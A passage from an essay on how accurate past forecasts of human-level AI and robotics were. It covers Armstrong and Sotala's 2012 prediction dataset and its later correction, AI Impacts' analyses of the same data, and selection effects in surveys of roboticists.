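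Coles, Thrun and Brooks were each more cautious about the problem they had worked on, as one would expect if experience reveals difficulties. Their caution did not always make them more accurate, since Coles was too pessimistic about the problem he knew best.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Individual cases can support almost any theory of who forecasts well. To avoid relying on them, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 AI predictions published since 1950. They analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He replaced ranges with their midpoints. Under this rule, Coles's forecast about language would become 2050, and its error would grow from three years to 28.

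They reported three main results:

- Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. For non-experts it was 13 of 33 (39%), and the overall patterns looked almost identical.
- The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.
- People did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of that point.

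Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of expert and non-expert predictions was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet behind it had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Brooks and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

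Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by occupation. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The predictions therefore differed by occupation, though the groups were small.

The resemblance between the failed predictions and the rest is also weak evidence about whether the rest will fail. A forecast made in 1990 for 2040 could not have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to be mostly short-range.

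AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. The median prediction was for 30 years ahead, and all six from before 1980 were for sooner than that. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so the early forecasters on record were probably unusually optimistic. But people who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Michie's poll, which had a median of 50 years, suggests that this gap was at least as wide in the 1970s.

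### Can anyone generalize about roboticists?

Armstrong and Sotala's collection is about human-level AI, so it does not show what roboticists expected of robots. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) is more relevant because it surveyed robotics experts, as well as AI experts and the public, on when computers would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Both groups of experts gave dates more than two decades later than the public did, and the roboticists' dates were slightly later than the AI experts'. This is decent evidence that roboticists in 2017 were not unusually optimistic, but it is not evidence about roboticists in the 1970s. The date they gave is also still far off, so their forecast cannot yet be checked.

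Surveys have a selection problem. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that people who agree to forecast human-level AI probably already think it a meaningful subject. Selection may also skew the views of a whole profession. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that if only the most optimistic people enter a field, its members will be too optimistic on average even if each reasons without bias. Someone who thought in 1975 that household robots were a century away had little reason to spend a career on them.

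Most of the cautious forecasts with dates come from Brooks, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. One mistaken view about hands or remote operators would affect many of them at once. Only a handful of other roboticists gave a cautious date that has already passed. These cases are enough to refute the claim that all roboticists were wild optimists, but far too few to estimate how many were cautious or whether the cautious ones were usually right.
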